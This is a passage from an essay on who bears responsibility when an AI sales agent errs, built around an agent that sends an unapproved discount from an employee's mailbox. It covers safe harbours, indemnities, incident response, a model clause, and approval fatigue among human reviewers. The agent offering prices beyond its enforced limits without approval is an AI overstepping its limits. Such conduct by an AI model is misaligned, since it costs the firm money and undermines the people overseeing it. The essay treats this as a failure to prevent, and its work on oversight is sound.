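US aviation has offered something similar for decades. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was a crime. In return, the authorities hear about hazards they might otherwise miss. Employers may be missing reports too. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* covers a survey by Writer, which sells AI to businesses. Three in ten employees surveyed didn't feel safe reporting harmful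 or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation.

The procedure has to be practical, because nobody will qualify for protection if it requires the manager to read all 120 emails. But it has to require more than a click on "I have reviewed this", since everybody would then qualify and the firm would gain nothing. A safe harbour should also exclude people who hide an error or knowingly leave it uncorrected.

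### Cover the employee's costs

An *indemnity* is a duty to cover another person's loss or legal costs. California imposes one on employers, but in many other places employees depend on what their employer promises. IMDA's legal working group considered contracts an effective way to allocate risk in advance, though normally only the parties can enforce them. The builder's promise to cover the firm's losses may not help the account manager, so the firm needs to promise the manager a separate indemnity.

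The indemnity should pay legal costs as they arise, because a manager who is repaid only after the case ends may need a loan to pay a lawyer. It should also bar the firm from suing the manager for its own $8,000, since a promise to cover outsiders' claims doesn't prevent that. The protection should continue after the employee leaves. Even then, the indemnity is worthless if the firm goes bankrupt without insurance.

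### What happens after an error

The firm should first contact the customer, save the logs and settings, and pause whatever caused the error. Saving the settings is urgent because a well-meaning administrator might correct them and erase the evidence of who chose automatic sending. The firm should then investigate the cause. The EDPS checklist requires a root-cause analysis after failures, under the heading "Failures trigger systemic reviews, not scapegoating".

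It also helps to define an incident beforehand. Passi and Singh would include unauthorised use of tools and work done by an unsound method, as well as security breaches. A sales firm could add any price offered outside its rules, even if the customer never accepted it. This would help the firm catch the problem before losing $8,000.

If an agent keeps making the same error and the firm only reminds staff to check more carefully, the firm is making its employees compensate for a faulty product. Reminders are the easiest way to close an investigation. Amazon went further after its outages by adding a second reviewer, though that would be too expensive for routine sales emails. The EDPS advises against deploying a system that often needs human intervention to avoid harm.

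### Which provisions have evidence behind them?

The best-supported provision is a limit on how many approvals an employee is asked to give. In an experiment, Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than they did early in a session. However, the experiment used programmers' commands, not emails.

The evidence on time and freedom to override comes from studies of real workplaces. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) used several methods to study the Polish system and found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all influenced how staff oversaw it. This is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it doesn't show how many minutes an employer should allow for each email.

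Recommendations for named owners, customer labels, safe harbours and indemnities rest mostly on judgment. IMDA's framework collects advice and companies' accounts of their own practices, and Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that their framework still needs testing. An employer could test a cap on approvals by planting the same harmless errors in two teams' drafts, applying the cap to one team and comparing how many errors each team catches.

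### A model clause

The clause below combines these provisions in under 150 words. A firm would need to adapt it to local law.

> Every agent has an owner who sets its limits, tests them and can stop the agent. An agent may offer prices or terms only within limits that software enforces, or after an employee approves the message. Employees are responsible for what they write, approve or knowingly leave uncorrected, and supervisors are responsible for giving them paid time to check agents' output. Anyone may, in good faith, reject an agent's output or stop an agent from using their account without penalty. The firm will not discipline employees for an agent's error if they reported it promptly once they knew of it and either followed this procedure or had no time to. Unless employees acted dishonestly or meant to cause harm, the firm will pay claims and legal costs arising from the agent's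 work and will not recover losses from them. The firm will keep the agent's records and show employees the relevant ones.

Under this clause, the head of sales, who owns the agent, is responsible for most of what went wrong with the $80,000 order. The agent offered a price with neither an enforced limit nor approval, which the clause forbids. The head of sales has to explain this and get the block installed.

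The account manager's supervisor is responsible for giving the manager time to check the emails. Expecting the manager to check them without scheduling hours for it also breaks the clause. If the supervisor personally switched on automatic sending without asking the owner, they would also share responsibility for the missing approval.

The account manager didn't write or approve the email and didn't know about it, so the manager's responsibility starts when the customer accepts. The manager must then report the error promptly and help the customer sort out the order, but owes the firm nothing. If the manager had noticed three similar offers the week before and kept quiet, the firm could discipline them, but still couldn't recover the $8,000 unless the manager had been dishonest or meant to cause harm.

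The weakest words in the clause are "had no time to", because anyone can claim to have been busy. The firm can reduce disputes over this by writing down how many messages it expects each person to check and how many minutes it allows for them. Employers who think the indemnity too generous to careless staff can still warn or dismiss them, and few would have recovered much money from them anyway.

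### What to do if there is no policy

An employee can start by asking in writing who is responsible for the agent. A friendly email is enough: "Who owns the sales agent that uses my mailbox, what prices can it offer, and how much time should I spend checking it?" The answer may solve the problem. If nobody replies, the email is still evidence that the employee raised the problem, but it is also evidence that they knew about the risk, so they shouldn't stop there.

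The next step is to narrow what the agent can do. The account manager could turn on review for messages that mention prices, or remove the agent's access to folders it doesn't need. If only an administrator can change the settings, or the boss has insisted on automatic sending, the account manager should ask for the change instead of quietly disconnecting the agent. The account manager also shouldn't connect a private agent to a work account without permission.

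A short record of what an employee checked may help later, such as "3 December: read 12 of 120 sent messages and searched the rest for 'discount'. Found nothing." The employee should also record accurately what they did not check, much as the Linux kernel project requires a statement of what nobody tested. Someone sending a report can likewise write that they checked the figures but not the sources. These notes belong on the firm's systems, because forwarding customers' emails to a private account could be a more serious offence than the discount.

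If an error gets through, the employee should tell the boss the same day and keep the original email. The account manager could write: "The agent offered this customer 10% off at 9:14. I hadn't seen the message before it went out. I've paused the agent and found no other offers this week." The account manager should also call the customer promptly, but only after finding out whether the firm will honour the price, since a careless promise could commit the firm to it. Judges have often been easier on lawyers who admitted AI errors early and fully. A boss may be less forgiving, but will probably find out anyway when the customer pays the discounted price of $72,000.
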